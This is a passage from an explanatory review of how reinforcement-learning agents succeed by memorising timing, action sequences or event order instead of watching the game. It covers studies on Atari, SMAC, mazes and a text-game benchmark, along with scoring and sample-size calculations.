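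A third method is to generate levels by program. Reveron-Fonseca used XLand-MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an integer called the map seed determines the walls and the starting positions of the agent and objects. After removing duplicate layouts, Reveron-Fonseca used 64 maps for training and 64 others for the main test, and held back another 64 until the analysis was fixed. Holding maps back guards against choosing the analysis or test levels that happen to give the most striking result. Anyone who tries dozens of variants and reports the largest drop runs the same risk.

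To make a controlled variant, the experimenter has to keep the map seed and change one setting of the generator. A new seed produces a new level because it changes the walls, the objects and the starting position together. The generator must already have that setting, and CoinRun's generator had no setting for the coin's position until someone changed the code.

### The scoring formulas

Success rates are easy to compare, but Atari games use different point scales. Blüml and colleagues use two formulas to put them on a common footing. The first is the human-normalized score,

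*HNS* = (*A* − *R*) / |*H* − *R*|,

where *A* is the agent's average score, *H* is a human expert's and *R* is that of random play. A value of 0 means that the agent does no better than random play, and 1 means that it matches the expert. The second formula is performance change,

*PC* = [(*M*_modif − *R*_modif) − (*M*_original − *R*_original)] / |*M*_original − *R*_original|,

where *M* is the agent's score on the modified or original game and *R* is the random score on the same version. *JAXtari* uses the same formula with different letters. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means that the agent has fallen to the level of random play on the variant.

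Pong gives a simple calculation. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and a PPO agent averages 18. Professional game testers average 14.6 and random play −20.7, so

*HNS* = (18 + 20.7) / |14.6 + 20.7| = 38.7 / 35.3 ≈ 1.10,

or 110% of the expert level. On a variant in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball, the agent scores −15. Blüml and colleagues measured random play at −20.62 on both versions, so

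*PC* = [(−15 + 20.62) − (18 + 20.62)] / |18 + 20.62| = (5.62 − 38.62) / 38.62 ≈ −0.85.

The agent has lost about 85% of its advantage over random play. Without subtracting the random scores, the result would be (−15 − 18)/18, a fall of 183%, which has no useful meaning.

Performance change compares a player only with itself. The non-expert human players in the same study averaged −15.19 on standard Pong and −12.2 on the variant, so their performance change is (8.42 − 5.43)/5.43, or about +55%. The agent's was −85%, even though the people scored less than three points higher than the agent on the variant. The percentages differ so much because the agent lost an ability it had on standard Pong and the people did not.

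The formula can also give misleading results when the original score is close to random, because the denominator is tiny. An agent that beats random play by two points on the original and by four on the variant has a performance change of +100%. Subtracting the random score also doesn't correct for a change in the highest possible score. If a variant removes enemies that were worth points, even a perfect player may score less. The invented level doesn't have this problem, because each episode counts only as a success or a failure.

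Blüml and colleagues combine results with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This limits the influence of a few exceptional runs, but it can also hide agents that did not learn the shortcut. Suppose eight agents have success rates on a variant of 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 91 and 95%. Their mean is 27%, but their interquartile mean, which uses only 5, 5, 6 and 7, is 5.75%. This describes the typical agent well but leaves out the agents at 91% and 95%, which did not learn the shortcut, so the individual results are worth publishing too.

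Researchers often show the uncertainty of an interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends. For each game, they draw runs at random from those available, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with. They then recalculate the interquartile mean, and repeat the process many times to see how much it varies. According to the paper, the resulting intervals are too narrow with only three runs per game. Blüml and colleagues and the JAXtari team both used three seeds, so their intervals probably understate the uncertainty. This matters a good deal for small changes but little for a collapse like the one in Pong.

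### How many trained agents a claim needs

The number of agents needed depends on how much the results vary and why. Reveron-Fonseca measured this by training 30 agents with memory and 30 without, in pairs that shared a training seed. The task was to find and pick up a red ball, and the advantage of memory turned out to be mostly one of knowing the time step. Each trained agent played 64 test maps once, and then three more times with new random choices, since the agents pick their actions partly by chance. The analysis of these repeats describes the result of seed *s* on map *m* in repeat *r* as

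*y*_smr = μ + *a*_s + *b*_m + (*ab*)_sm + *e*_smr.

Here μ is the overall average, *a*_s is how much better or worse that trained agent is than the others, and *b*_m is how easy the map is. The term (*ab*)_sm covers maps that suit one agent more than another, and *e*_smr is the luck in a single play. Training more agents averages out *a*_s, while replaying the same maps reduces only *e*_smr.

When both members of a pair play the same fixed set of maps, the general ease of each map cancels out. Applied to the difference between the two, the model gives a variance for one pair of

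*V* = σ²_seed + σ²_seed×map / *n*_m + σ²_noise / (*n*_m *n*_r),

where *n*_m is the number of maps and *n*_r the number of times each agent plays them. Suppose the true gap is δ and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The number of pairs required is

*n*_s = (1.96 + 0.84)² *V* / δ², rounded up.

The published results imply a *V* of about 0.0134 for final success, which is a spread of about 12 percentage points between pairs. Detecting a gap of 5 points then requires 7.85 × 0.0134 / 0.05² ≈ 42.1 pairs, which rounds up to 43. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

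| Measure | 20-point gap | 10-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success, one evaluation | 3 | 11 | 43 |
| Final success, three evaluations | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| Task acquired (yes or no), one evaluation | 24 | 93 | 369 |
| Task acquired (yes or no), three evaluations | 12 | 46 | 183 |

When the measure is final success, extra evaluations only slightly reduce the number of pairs needed, because luck accounts for only 25% of the variance and the rest comes from real differences between trained agents. Luck accounted for 76% of the variance in the yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent "acquired" the task. An agent met that standard if its success rate was at least 75% at two checkpoints in a row during training, with 32 plays at each. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved checkpoints, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory.

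If an agent's true success rate is 75%, the standard error over 32 independent plays is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 32) ≈ 0.077, so its measured rate could easily be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It therefore has a roughly even chance of passing the threshold. Using a cut-off on the variant to decide which agents have a shortcut would have the same problem, so it is safer to report how much each agent's success rate falls.

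The counts in the table come from one task, one training algorithm and small networks. Other experiments will have a different *V*, which a small pilot can estimate. In the invented gate experiment, the ten differences had a standard deviation of 13.4 points, so *V* is about 0.018. Ten agents are plenty to detect a fall of 52 points, but detecting a fall of 10 points would take 15. JAXtari agents took 32 minutes on average to train from pixels for 100 million steps on one graphics processor, so training 15 would take about eight hours.

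When the claim is about levels in general, more agents cannot make up for too few levels. The ease of the particular maps no longer cancels out, and *V* is not the only source of error. With 64 test maps, Reveron-Fonseca would need 178 pairs to estimate the average gap on new maps to within 5 points, compared with 21 pairs to estimate it on the fixed set. Estimating the success rate of the memory-free agents alone to that precision would require more maps, regardless of the number of seeds.

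## Relying on fixed timing

The step-counter in the invented level walks through the gate at step 40 because the gate has always been open at that step, but it still reads the sign and looks for the star. An open-loop policy, by contrast, acts on the step number alone and ignores everything that happens in the game. Whether such a policy can win depends on the game as well as the agent, and researchers have found that such policies can win in several widely used test environments.

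### Why a list of actions can win

Let *s*ₜ be the complete state of a game at step *t*, and *a*ₜ the action the agent takes there. If the game has no randomness, these two determine the next state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

If every episode also starts in the same state, replaying the same list of actions produces the same episode and the same score. A list can therefore match any score that an agent reaches by watching the game, because someone can record the agent's actions and play them back. In a team game, each agent needs its own list.

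In a game that always starts the same way and has no randomness, an agent that always takes the same actions sees the same screen at step 40 of every episode, so reacting to the screen and counting to 40 lead to the same move. Even if a fixed list of actions can win such a game, the list may be hard to find, and a trained agent may not have learned one.

### Memorised play on Atari

Atari 2600 games meet both conditions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the console had no source of random numbers and that the research software always started each game in the same state. The Farama Foundation, which maintains a popular toolkit for running these games, still warns in its documentation that agents could do extremely well by memorising actions and ignoring the screen.

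Some of the same researchers had designed an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this determinism. It stores the histories of its past play as a branching tree and records what followed each action. One try of an action at each point in the tree is enough, because the outcome never varies. The Brute then follows the best path it has found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. The stored histories include what appeared on the screen, but in a deterministic game the actions alone determine that.

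Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods, DQN and Sarsa(λ). Sarsa(λ) is the older algorithm, and here it used hand-designed image features. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of play, both in the deterministic games and with sticky actions.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
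| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute beat both learners at Asterix and Space Invaders but lost at the other three, and it barely scored in Freeway. A winning list of actions must exist for Freeway, since DQN's best episode would supply one, but the Brute didn't find it. In an earlier comparison from 2015, which scored agents differently, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

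Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a remedy. At each step, the game carries out the agent's new action with probability 1 − ς and repeats the previous one with probability ς, which they set to 0.25. If the agent keeps choosing the new action, the chance that it starts exactly *k* steps late is ς*ᵏ*(1 − ς). That is 75% for no delay, about 19% for one step and about 5% for two, so the average delay is only a third of a step. A player who is watching the game can easily correct for this, but a fixed list of actions can't adjust, and its delays add up. If the list changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

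With sticky actions, the Brute lost 62% to 96% of its score in the four games where it had scored high enough for the percentage to be meaningful. DQN was almost unaffected. Sarsa(λ) lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, so sticky actions can make a game somewhat harder even for a method that doesn't memorise.

All three algorithms trained and played with sticky actions, so the table shows which methods can learn when exact replay is impossible. It doesn't show whether a DQN agent trained in the deterministic games had learned to respond to the screen. An experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to testing this. Agents that had evolved in deterministic Atari games did significantly worse when the tests included mild randomness. Agents that had evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with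 the change.

### What each kind of randomness leaves open

Researchers had already tried several other ways to stop memorised play. The simplest is the random idle start, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of steps before it takes control. This defeats a single list of actions that begins at step 0, but the rest of the game is still deterministic, so an agent can work out which start it got and replay the list that fits. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well, and that idle starts have no effect in Freeway.

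| Method | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random idle start | One list for every episode | A separate list for each start |
| Start taken from a human's game | One list for every episode | A separate list for each start; scores from different starts are hard to compare |
| Occasional random action | Exact replay at any point | One wrong move can kill an agent that plays well |
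| Each action lasts a random number of frames | Exact replay at any point | The agent can't react until the action ends |
| Sticky actions | Exact replay at any point | Events that the game triggers at a fixed time |

The difference between sticky actions and random actions is clear in Q\*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid and dies if it jumps off the edge. A random action can make it jump off without warning. With sticky actions, an agent can stop pressing a direction shortly before the edge, and the old action will very probably have ended before the character gets there.

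Machado and colleagues don't discuss the limit in the table's last entry, which is that sticky actions change what the agent does but not when the game's events happen. In the invented level, the gate would still open at step 40. An agent that counts steps could arrive early, wait and set off at step 40, and a delay of a step or two would hardly matter because the gate stays open for ten. Sticky actions therefore rule out a memorised list of moves, but ruling out reliance on the clock requires the game to vary when events happen.

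### StarCraft battles played almost blind

The Brute is a special-purpose algorithm. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked whether ordinary learning algorithms could also succeed without seeing the game. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battles, or maps, from the strategy game *StarCraft II*. A separate agent controls each unit in one army, while the game's built-in AI controls the other. Each map always has the same unit types and starting positions.

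Ellis and colleagues trained closed-loop policies on the usual observations plus the step number. They trained open-loop policies on only the step number and the agent's own identity, so these policies could learn only how likely each action should be at each step. They used both MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and QMIX, which extends DQN to teams. They ran QMIX only on the maps that the open-loop MAPPO policies hadn't completely solved.

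The open-loop policies did worse overall, but the gap varied widely across maps. On several maps, MAPPO won as often with the step number alone as with full observations. On two maps where a group of marines faces a slightly larger group, the open-loop policies fell well behind but still won often. On another, where two units face 64, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing but open-loop QMIX did well, so one algorithm's failure does not prove that a map requires observation. The open-loop policies failed under both algorithms on only four maps. In one of these, six units must block a narrow corridor to hold off 24 attackers.

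These policies still received some information about the game, because the software gave them a list of the actions currently possible. Attacking a particular enemy is possible only when that enemy is within range, so a policy could put a high probability on attacking at every step and rely on the list to delay the attack until an enemy came close. Ellis and colleagues suspected that agents benefit from the list in this way, and removed it from a harder version of their benchmark. The open-loop results show that the agents needed very little information, but they do not quite show that a fixed sequence of actions would win.

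Another experiment tested value estimates, which predict how much reward the team will still collect. Ellis and colleagues recorded battles by trained QMIX agents, hid some of the features in the recordings, and trained new networks to predict the original agents' estimates from what remained. With all the features hidden, the new networks could use only the passing of time, yet their error peaked at about 15% of the mean value and was 5–10% for most of the episode. The average error was highest on the map with five marines against six, at 21%, but it was 14% there even with nothing hidden.

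An open-loop policy can fail even when the value is predictable. On the corridor map, the average error in predicting the value with everything hidden was under 8%, yet no open-loop policy learned to play the map. The value estimate measures how well the battle is going, while the right action may depend on which enemy has just come into range. The recordings also came from trained agents, whose battles probably follow much the same course each time. As in the T-Maze, a quantity that is easy to predict along an agent's usual route can be hard to predict elsewhere.

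### How random teams and positions changed the result

The new benchmark, SMACv2, randomises each team's units and starting positions before every episode. In some battles the armies mirror each other across the map, and in others the enemy surrounds the agents' team. It also gives each type of unit its true sight range and attack range, with a minimum attack range for close-combat units. An agent no longer knows in advance what kind of unit it controls or where the enemy will be, so no single list suits every episode.

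The open-loop policy failed to learn any of the new maps, including ones that MAPPO and QMIX won often. Hiding all the features raised the error in the predicted values by at least 12% of the mean value on the new maps, compared with at most 7% on the original maps.

Most of this randomness comes at the start of the episode, so the objection to idle starts applies in principle. An agent could look once, identify the opening and then play from memory. But there are far too many openings here to store a list of actions for each one, because three types can be assigned to five units in 3⁵ = 243 ways and the random positions multiply that number enormously. The open-loop policies never saw even the opening, so their failure shows only that an agent must look at least once. The value estimates are better evidence that it must keep looking, because hiding the enemies' health made the predictions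 worse throughout the episode on every new map that Ellis and colleagues tested.

Agents can sometimes do well without even knowing the step number. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, trained agents that each controlled part of a simulated robot and received no observations at all. On some robots, these agents still earned substantial rewards. The researchers also found that memory gave a large advantage on a SMACv2-style map, which suggests that the redesign did create a need to use past observations.

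A larger comparison makes that conclusion less certain. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory on 37 team tasks. Memory significantly improved scores on 16 of them, including all three SMACv2-style maps and all nine maps in the original style. If the step number is nearly enough to win many of the original maps, it is odd that memory helps on all of them. One possible explanation is that, without a clock, agents need memory to keep track of how many steps have passed. The paper can't test this explanation because it did not include a memory-free network with a clock.

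### Memory or a clock

Reveron-Fonseca ran that comparison on the red-ball task. The agent has 32 steps to pick up the ball in a 7 × 7 grid, with a green key as a distractor. It sees only a 5 × 5 area in front of it, so the ball is often out of view. Picking up the ball at step *t* earns a reward of 1 − 0.9*t*/32, which is 0.775 at step 8 and 0.1 at step 32.

The agent with memory was an LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. The memory-free agents were plain networks that responded only to the current view, though some also received a clock, the number *t*/32. Reveron-Fonseca scored all the agents on 64 maps that none of them had played before.

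| Agent | Clock | Success |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 95.0% |
| Memory-free network of the same size | yes | 91.7% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | yes | 91.5% |
| Memory-free network a quarter of the size | yes | 90.7% |
| Memory-free network that sees the last four views | yes | 74.2% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | no | 67.0% |
| Memory-free network of the same size | no | 65.1% |
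| Memory-free network a quarter of the size | no | 61.9% |

The LSTM beats the small memory-free network by about 34 percentage points, but most of that gap disappears when the memory-free network has a clock. Comparing the LSTM only with the small network would therefore overstate how much remembering the maze helps. Before the experiment, Reveron-Fonseca predicted that the LSTM would beat the equally large network with a clock by at least 15 points. The actual lead was 3.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 6.0.

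Reveron-Fonseca broke down the 34-point gap by making one change at a time to the small network. Making it larger accounted for 9% of the gap, adding the clock for 78%, and whatever else the LSTM does for the remaining 13%. The first two shares depend slightly on the order. If the clock is added first, it accounts for 28.8 of the 34.1 points (84%), based on the published differences, and the extra size accounts for only 1 point (3%). The remaining 13%, which is the same in either order, could reflect memory of the maze or a better use of time, and the experiment can't separate the two.

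The LSTM had no clock input, so it must have tracked time internally. Reveron-Fonseca checked this with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the step number from the network's internal state. On maps not used for fitting, the probe explained 84% of the variation in the step number. With an untrained LSTM it still explained 52%, because the state of such a network drifts as inputs arrive. The probe could not predict the step number from the current view, or from an LSTM whose state was erased at every step.

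A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The evidence of use comes from erasing the LSTM's state, which lowered performance by 28 points, and then giving the erased network a clock, which restored 24 of them. So on this task, the LSTM used its memory mainly to keep track of time. The effect could be much smaller in a game with no deadline.

### When using the time is legitimate

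An agent that uses the step number in this task isn't necessarily taking a shortcut, because the episode ends at step 32 and the reward shrinks until then. Searching a distant corner makes sense with 30 steps left but not with three. Reveron-Fonseca cites earlier work by Pardo and colleagues showing that an agent under a time limit lacks necessary information if it can't tell how much time remains.

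The clock becomes a shortcut when the agent uses it in place of something it ought to observe. In the invented level, hurrying as step 100 approaches is sensible because the episode ends then, but walking forward at step 40 without checking the gate is a shortcut. The late gate opens after step 40 while the time limit stays the same, so the test exposes the shortcut without changing the reason to hurry near step 100.

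It is also unclear how Reveron-Fonseca's agents used the clock. The paper's explanation is that the clock makes the training signal more accurate, because the same view is worth less late in an episode than early on, and a network without a clock has to average the two values. But the clock could also affect the agent's movements directly. An agent with neither memory nor a clock has to choose its action with the same probabilities whether it faces a wall at step 3 or step 20, whereas an agent with a clock can turn at one step and walk on at the other. Feeding a trained agent a false step number would help distinguish these explanations. If the clock mattered only for training, the agent's behaviour should hardly change.

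### Checking whether a game permits replay

Before worrying about memorised moves, an experimenter can check whether replaying the same actions produces the same result. Gezgin, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) did this in *DSLE* for *Dark Souls: Remastered*, an action game known for difficult fights against powerful enemies called bosses. Their software lets agents play all 22 boss fights in the unmodified game. They loaded the same saved game ten times and sent the same actions each time: attack, step forward, attack, roll forward, repeated for up to 200 steps. They recorded the health of the player and the boss after every step.

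The ten runs had diverged by step 12, about three seconds into the fight, as each action lasts a quarter of a second. They ended after 134 to 200 steps. Gezgin and colleagues conclude that an agent could exploit regularities at the start of a fight, such as the boss's entrance, but needs to watch the game to do well reliably.

The divergence rules out exact replay of a whole fight on their system. It could come from random choices by the boss or from small variations in when the software delivers each key press. The cause matters to anyone who runs the game differently because, as Machado and colleagues point out, an environment whose only randomness comes from communication delays becomes deterministic again if communication is fast enough.

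A nearly fixed routine can win even if runs diverge. Gezgin and colleagues also tested a simple script that alternates between stepping forward and attacking, and heals when the player's health is below 40%. It beat the game's first boss in 63 of 100 fights, but never beat any of the four harder bosses in the main comparison. To find out whether memorised play can win, an experimenter should therefore compare scores as well as check whether the runs match.

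Ten matching runs would also be weaker evidence than ten diverging ones. If one run in 20 departs from the usual course, there is still about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten runs follow it, so a test of this size could easily miss rare randomness.

### Moving events in time

To test whether an existing agent relies on timing, the experimenter has to change when an event happens, as with the late gate, and see whether the agent changes when it acts. Training a policy on the clock or replaying a list of actions doesn't test this.

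In *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to pick the longest of three signals, with delays of 30 steps between them. The length of the delays doesn't affect the correct answer, but the agent's accuracy fell when they lengthened the delays without retraining it.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the agent had forgotten the earlier signals during the longer wait by retraining only the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice. Accuracy partly recovered, so the state must still have contained useful information about the signals, which the original output layer could decode properly only after a delay of the usual length. In networks with a different, random initial set-up, accuracy fell to chance when the delay reached about 175 steps. Retraining the output layer did not help these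 networks, so forgetting is the more likely explanation for their failure.

Designers can also vary the timing of events within the game itself. Tessera and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper, using a game in which agents earn rewards by predicting one another's actions. When four agents learned together, those without observations scored 8.9 to 9.2, close to the 9.6 to 10.0 of agents that could see, because all of them had settled into fixed habits. The researchers then trained new agents alongside two scripted partners. Each partner repeated an action for a set number of steps before switching to the next, and started every episode at a random point in its cycle, so agents could no longer predict the switches by counting steps from the start of the episode. Agents without observations failed to predict the partners, while agents with both observations and memory learned to.

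### What each test can establish

| Test | About the game | About a particular agent |
|---|---|---|
| Train a policy that sees only the clock | If it wins, a high score doesn't show that an agent watches the game. If it loses, the game may require observation, or the policy may have failed to learn | Nothing, because the test trains a new policy |
| Replay recorded actions | If the runs diverge, exact replay is impossible. If they match, it is probably possible from that start | If the agent scores well above its own replayed actions, it must be reacting to the game |
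| Move an event in time | Little, beyond whether the altered level is still playable | If it fails here but passes an equally unfamiliar control, it relies on when the event happens |

The replay test is informative only when the game has some randomness. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its episodes, but replaying the action lists recorded from those episodes wins only 20% of the time. A purely open-loop agent, which only plays a list of actions, would do equally well both ways, so this agent must be using what it observes. In a deterministic game, the two scores would be equal for any agent, even one that uses its observations. The experimenter should also replay the lists from lost episodes, because using only the winning lists would inflate the replay score.

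In the invented level, two of the three tests would fail to expose the step-counter. A policy that saw only the clock would have to guess which exit has the star, so it would lose about half the time if the star is equally often on the left and the right. An experimenter could correctly conclude that the level requires observation, but this wouldn't expose the step-counter, because it observes the star. Replaying the step-counter's actions on the same level would succeed, and so would replaying the gate-watcher's. Only the late-gate test would distinguish the two, because the step-counter reacts to everything in the level except the gate.

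## Relying on a fixed order of events

In the invented level, the agent that repeats a fixed order always pulls the red lever first, whatever the sign shows. An agent that relies on order uses the end of one event as its cue for the next action, without checking what the level requires at that point.

An agent can learn to rely on the order of events if that order never varies in training, because it is then never penalised for ignoring the sign. To follow the order, the agent needs some record of its progress, such as a memory of which events have happened. If it has no memory, it needs a trace on the screen, such as a lever that stays down. The agent may still react to almost everything else in the game, unlike an open-loop policy.

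### What can come in a fixed order

The events can be subgoals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. Shah and colleagues found a simple case outside games. They gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which the model evaluates an expression with two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3, by asking for the missing values and then answering. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, so it had not simply learned to ask twice. But when there were no unknowns, it still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

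Opponents and obstacles can also come in a fixed order. If a swordsman always appears before an archer, an agent could raise its shield as soon as the swordsman falls, without looking at who comes next. Finally, a whole game can repeat from one episode to the next, with the same map and the same hidden recipes, so a sequence of actions that worked once keeps working.

There is less direct evidence about order than about timing. Controlled experiments that swap opponents or obstacles in an otherwise unchanged level are hard to find, and the clearest test of subgoals uses a single small corridor.

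Repeating an order is not a shortcut if the game requires it. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2023) uses a game in which players clear a board by putting each piece into one of four corner buckets. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts each piece. Under the Clockwise rule, the correct bucket moves one corner clockwise after each accepted piece, so a player can ignore the pieces and still play perfectly. Under Shape Match, each shape has its own bucket. A random move has a one-in-four chance of success under either rule.

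Both learning algorithms tested, including a version of DQN, made fewer errors on Clockwise than on Shape Match, while people found the two about equally hard. Networks may therefore sometimes learn an order more easily than the feature that should determine the action. But Pulick and colleagues suspect that their encoding of the board made shapes unusually hard to learn, and the networks also received their last six moves as input.

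### The Key2Door maze

In Suau and colleagues' Key2Door maze, the agent has to collect a key near the left end of a corridor and then open a door at the right end. It observes its location but not whether it has the key, so the correct direction in the middle of the corridor depends on where it has already been. The agent can keep track of this because its network receives a stack of past observations.

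Every training episode starts in the first cell. Once the agent has learned the shortest route, it always has the key from the third cell onwards. It can therefore rely on its location instead of remembering that it collected the key, just as location replaced the signal in the T-Maze.

In the altered maze, every episode starts in the second-to-last cell, close to the door. The agent should walk back, fetch the key and return. In training, it always had the key by the time it reached that cell, so a policy that uses only location heads for the door without the key.

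As in the T-Maze, PPO agents got worse at the altered version as they settled on their route, while DQN declined only when its store of past experience was small. Suau and colleagues tried adding randomness by replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones and letting DQN with the small store keep exploring 10% of the time. This did not help, although it had helped in the other two mazes. One possible reason is that a few random steps in the corridor seldom take an agent all the way to the door without the key, whereas a single one can easily put it on the wrong path in the T-Maze.

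The evidence is weaker than in the T-Maze, where the researchers also switched the signal in the network's input and measured the response. In Key2Door they relied only on the fall in return. The starting cell was familiar, but the agent had never been there without a history of earlier cells, and that unfamiliar input might have contributed to the failure. Starting the agent in the same cell with the key already collected would help separate the explanations, because a policy that uses location alone would then succeed.

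### Copying a partner's order

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) describes an agent that learned to take the order of events from someone else. The agent moves through a 3D landscape and must visit coloured spheres in a repeating order, which the software draws at random for each task. It earns 1 point for the correct next sphere and loses 1 for a wrong one, and the first sphere always earns a point. Either direction round the cycle counts as correct, so with *n* spheres the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(*n* − 1)!, or 1 in 12 for five spheres.

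During training, an expert bot that knew the order was often present and sometimes left partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to repeat the order after it left. The expert demonstrated only one of two equally good directions, and the agent consistently chose that one, so it was using the demonstration rather than just reacting to the bot's presence.

Shah and colleagues then paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still steered well around obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert and kept losing points, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received.

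The researchers plotted the agent's scores with each partner and described its score with the anti-expert as far worse than a random policy's. Doing nothing or acting at random usually earns 0 or 1. An agent that gets every sphere after the first one wrong has 2 − *m* points after *m* visits, which is −8 after ten. When the researchers instead turned the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The large losses therefore came from the agent competently copying the anti-expert, which unfamiliar input alone does not cause.

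The order changed with every task, so this agent had not memorised one. In training, the partner's order was always right, and the agent never learned to check it against the rewards. Because the anti-expert never left, the test also does not show whether the agent was copying the order or just staying close to its partner. If the anti-expert disappeared halfway through and the agent continued in the wrong order, that would show it was relying on a remembered order.

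### Repeated and reshuffled games

An agent that improves with practice may have learned a rule or just a sequence of actions that happens to work. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 20 new text games whose rules they must discover. The models' weights don't change, but most agents can carry notes or records from one episode to the next. Ten games are fixed, so every episode repeats the same instance. The other ten are re-shuffled, so details such as menus or guests change while the underlying rule stays the same.

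The fixed and re-shuffled games are different games, so a gap between their average scores could come from a difference in difficulty. Li and colleagues therefore also ran the re-shuffled games with one instance repeated ten times, and compared how fast the agents improved. In the table, average scores are percentages of a reference score for each game, and improvement is the slope of a line fitted to the scores from ten episodes, in points per episode. All these models used OpenCode, a program that lets a model run commands and save files.

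| Model | Average, fixed games | Average, re-shuffled games | Improvement, same instance | Improvement, changing instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.2 | 52.2 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.0 | 47.9 | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.2 | 53.4 | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.3 | 26.8 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 41.9 | 40.3 | 3.72 | 1.78 |
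| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.8 | 42.3 | 4.49 | 2.34 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest averages under OpenCode, 57.2 on fixed games and 65.3 on re-shuffled ones, but was not part of the controlled comparison.

All seven models improved even when the instance kept changing, which replaying one memorised sequence can't explain. A version of Opus 5 that kept nothing between episodes did not improve in either condition, so the gains depended on carrying experience over. Six of the seven improved more slowly when the instance changed, and Sonnet 5 lost more than half its rate of improvement. The smaller differences may be chance, because each slope comes from only three trials per game, and in the main results the slopes on re-shuffled games typically varied by 1 to 2 points between trials.

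Slower improvement does not prove that an agent memorised a sequence either. In the game SynergyCorp, the player has to find out which actions please each boss. By the tenth episode of one trial, Opus 5 was using clues on the bosses' desks that it had learned to read earlier, and it scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 was not replaying old moves, but it scored 67 because it failed to carry over the rule for reading the clues and tested each new boss's preferences from scratch.

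Poisoner, in which the player serves dishes to a king with hidden tastes, gives a clearer example of a fixed habit. In three of the five episodes of one trial, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had accepted some first dishes and rejected others. It described this as its policy in its saved notes. Opus 5 instead worked out a rule based on five features of the food and repeatedly scored 100 on new menus.

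In a fixed game, repeating a sequence is often sensible, though it can stop an agent from finding a better one. After one failed combination in the game GemForge, Opus 5 concluded that it should never combine third-tier gems. It then repeated a plan worth 426 points when 791 were possible. Li and colleagues also measured how similar the action sequences were in consecutive episodes of fixed games, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.66 for agents using Opus 5 and 0.54 for the three best human players of each game.

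A more direct test would let an agent practise on one repeated instance and then switch it to another. The agent should keep most of its gains if it had learned the rule, and lose them if it had memorised a sequence.

### Separating order from timing

An agent that has always met the same events at the same steps could be relying on their order, their timing or both. Suppose a red lamp lights at step 10, a blue one at step 20 and a green one at step 30, and the agent must press the matching button within three steps of each. It has to know when to press and which button to press, and for each it can either watch the lamps or rely on what it memorized in training.

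One variant keeps the order but changes the intervals, so the lamps light at steps 10, 25 and 32. Another keeps the original steps but changes the order to blue, green, red.

| What the policy does | Standard level | New intervals | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches for each lamp and reads its colour | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Watches for each lamp but presses red, blue, green | succeeds | succeeds | **fails** |
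| Presses at steps 10, 20 and 30 but reads the colour | succeeds | **fails** | succeeds |
| Presses red, blue, green at steps 10, 20 and 30 | succeeds | **fails** | **fails** |

A policy might also wait for the first lamp and then press every ten steps. It would fail with the new intervals, just like a policy that counts from the start of the episode. Lighting all three lamps five steps late would distinguish the two, because only the policy that counts from the start would fail.

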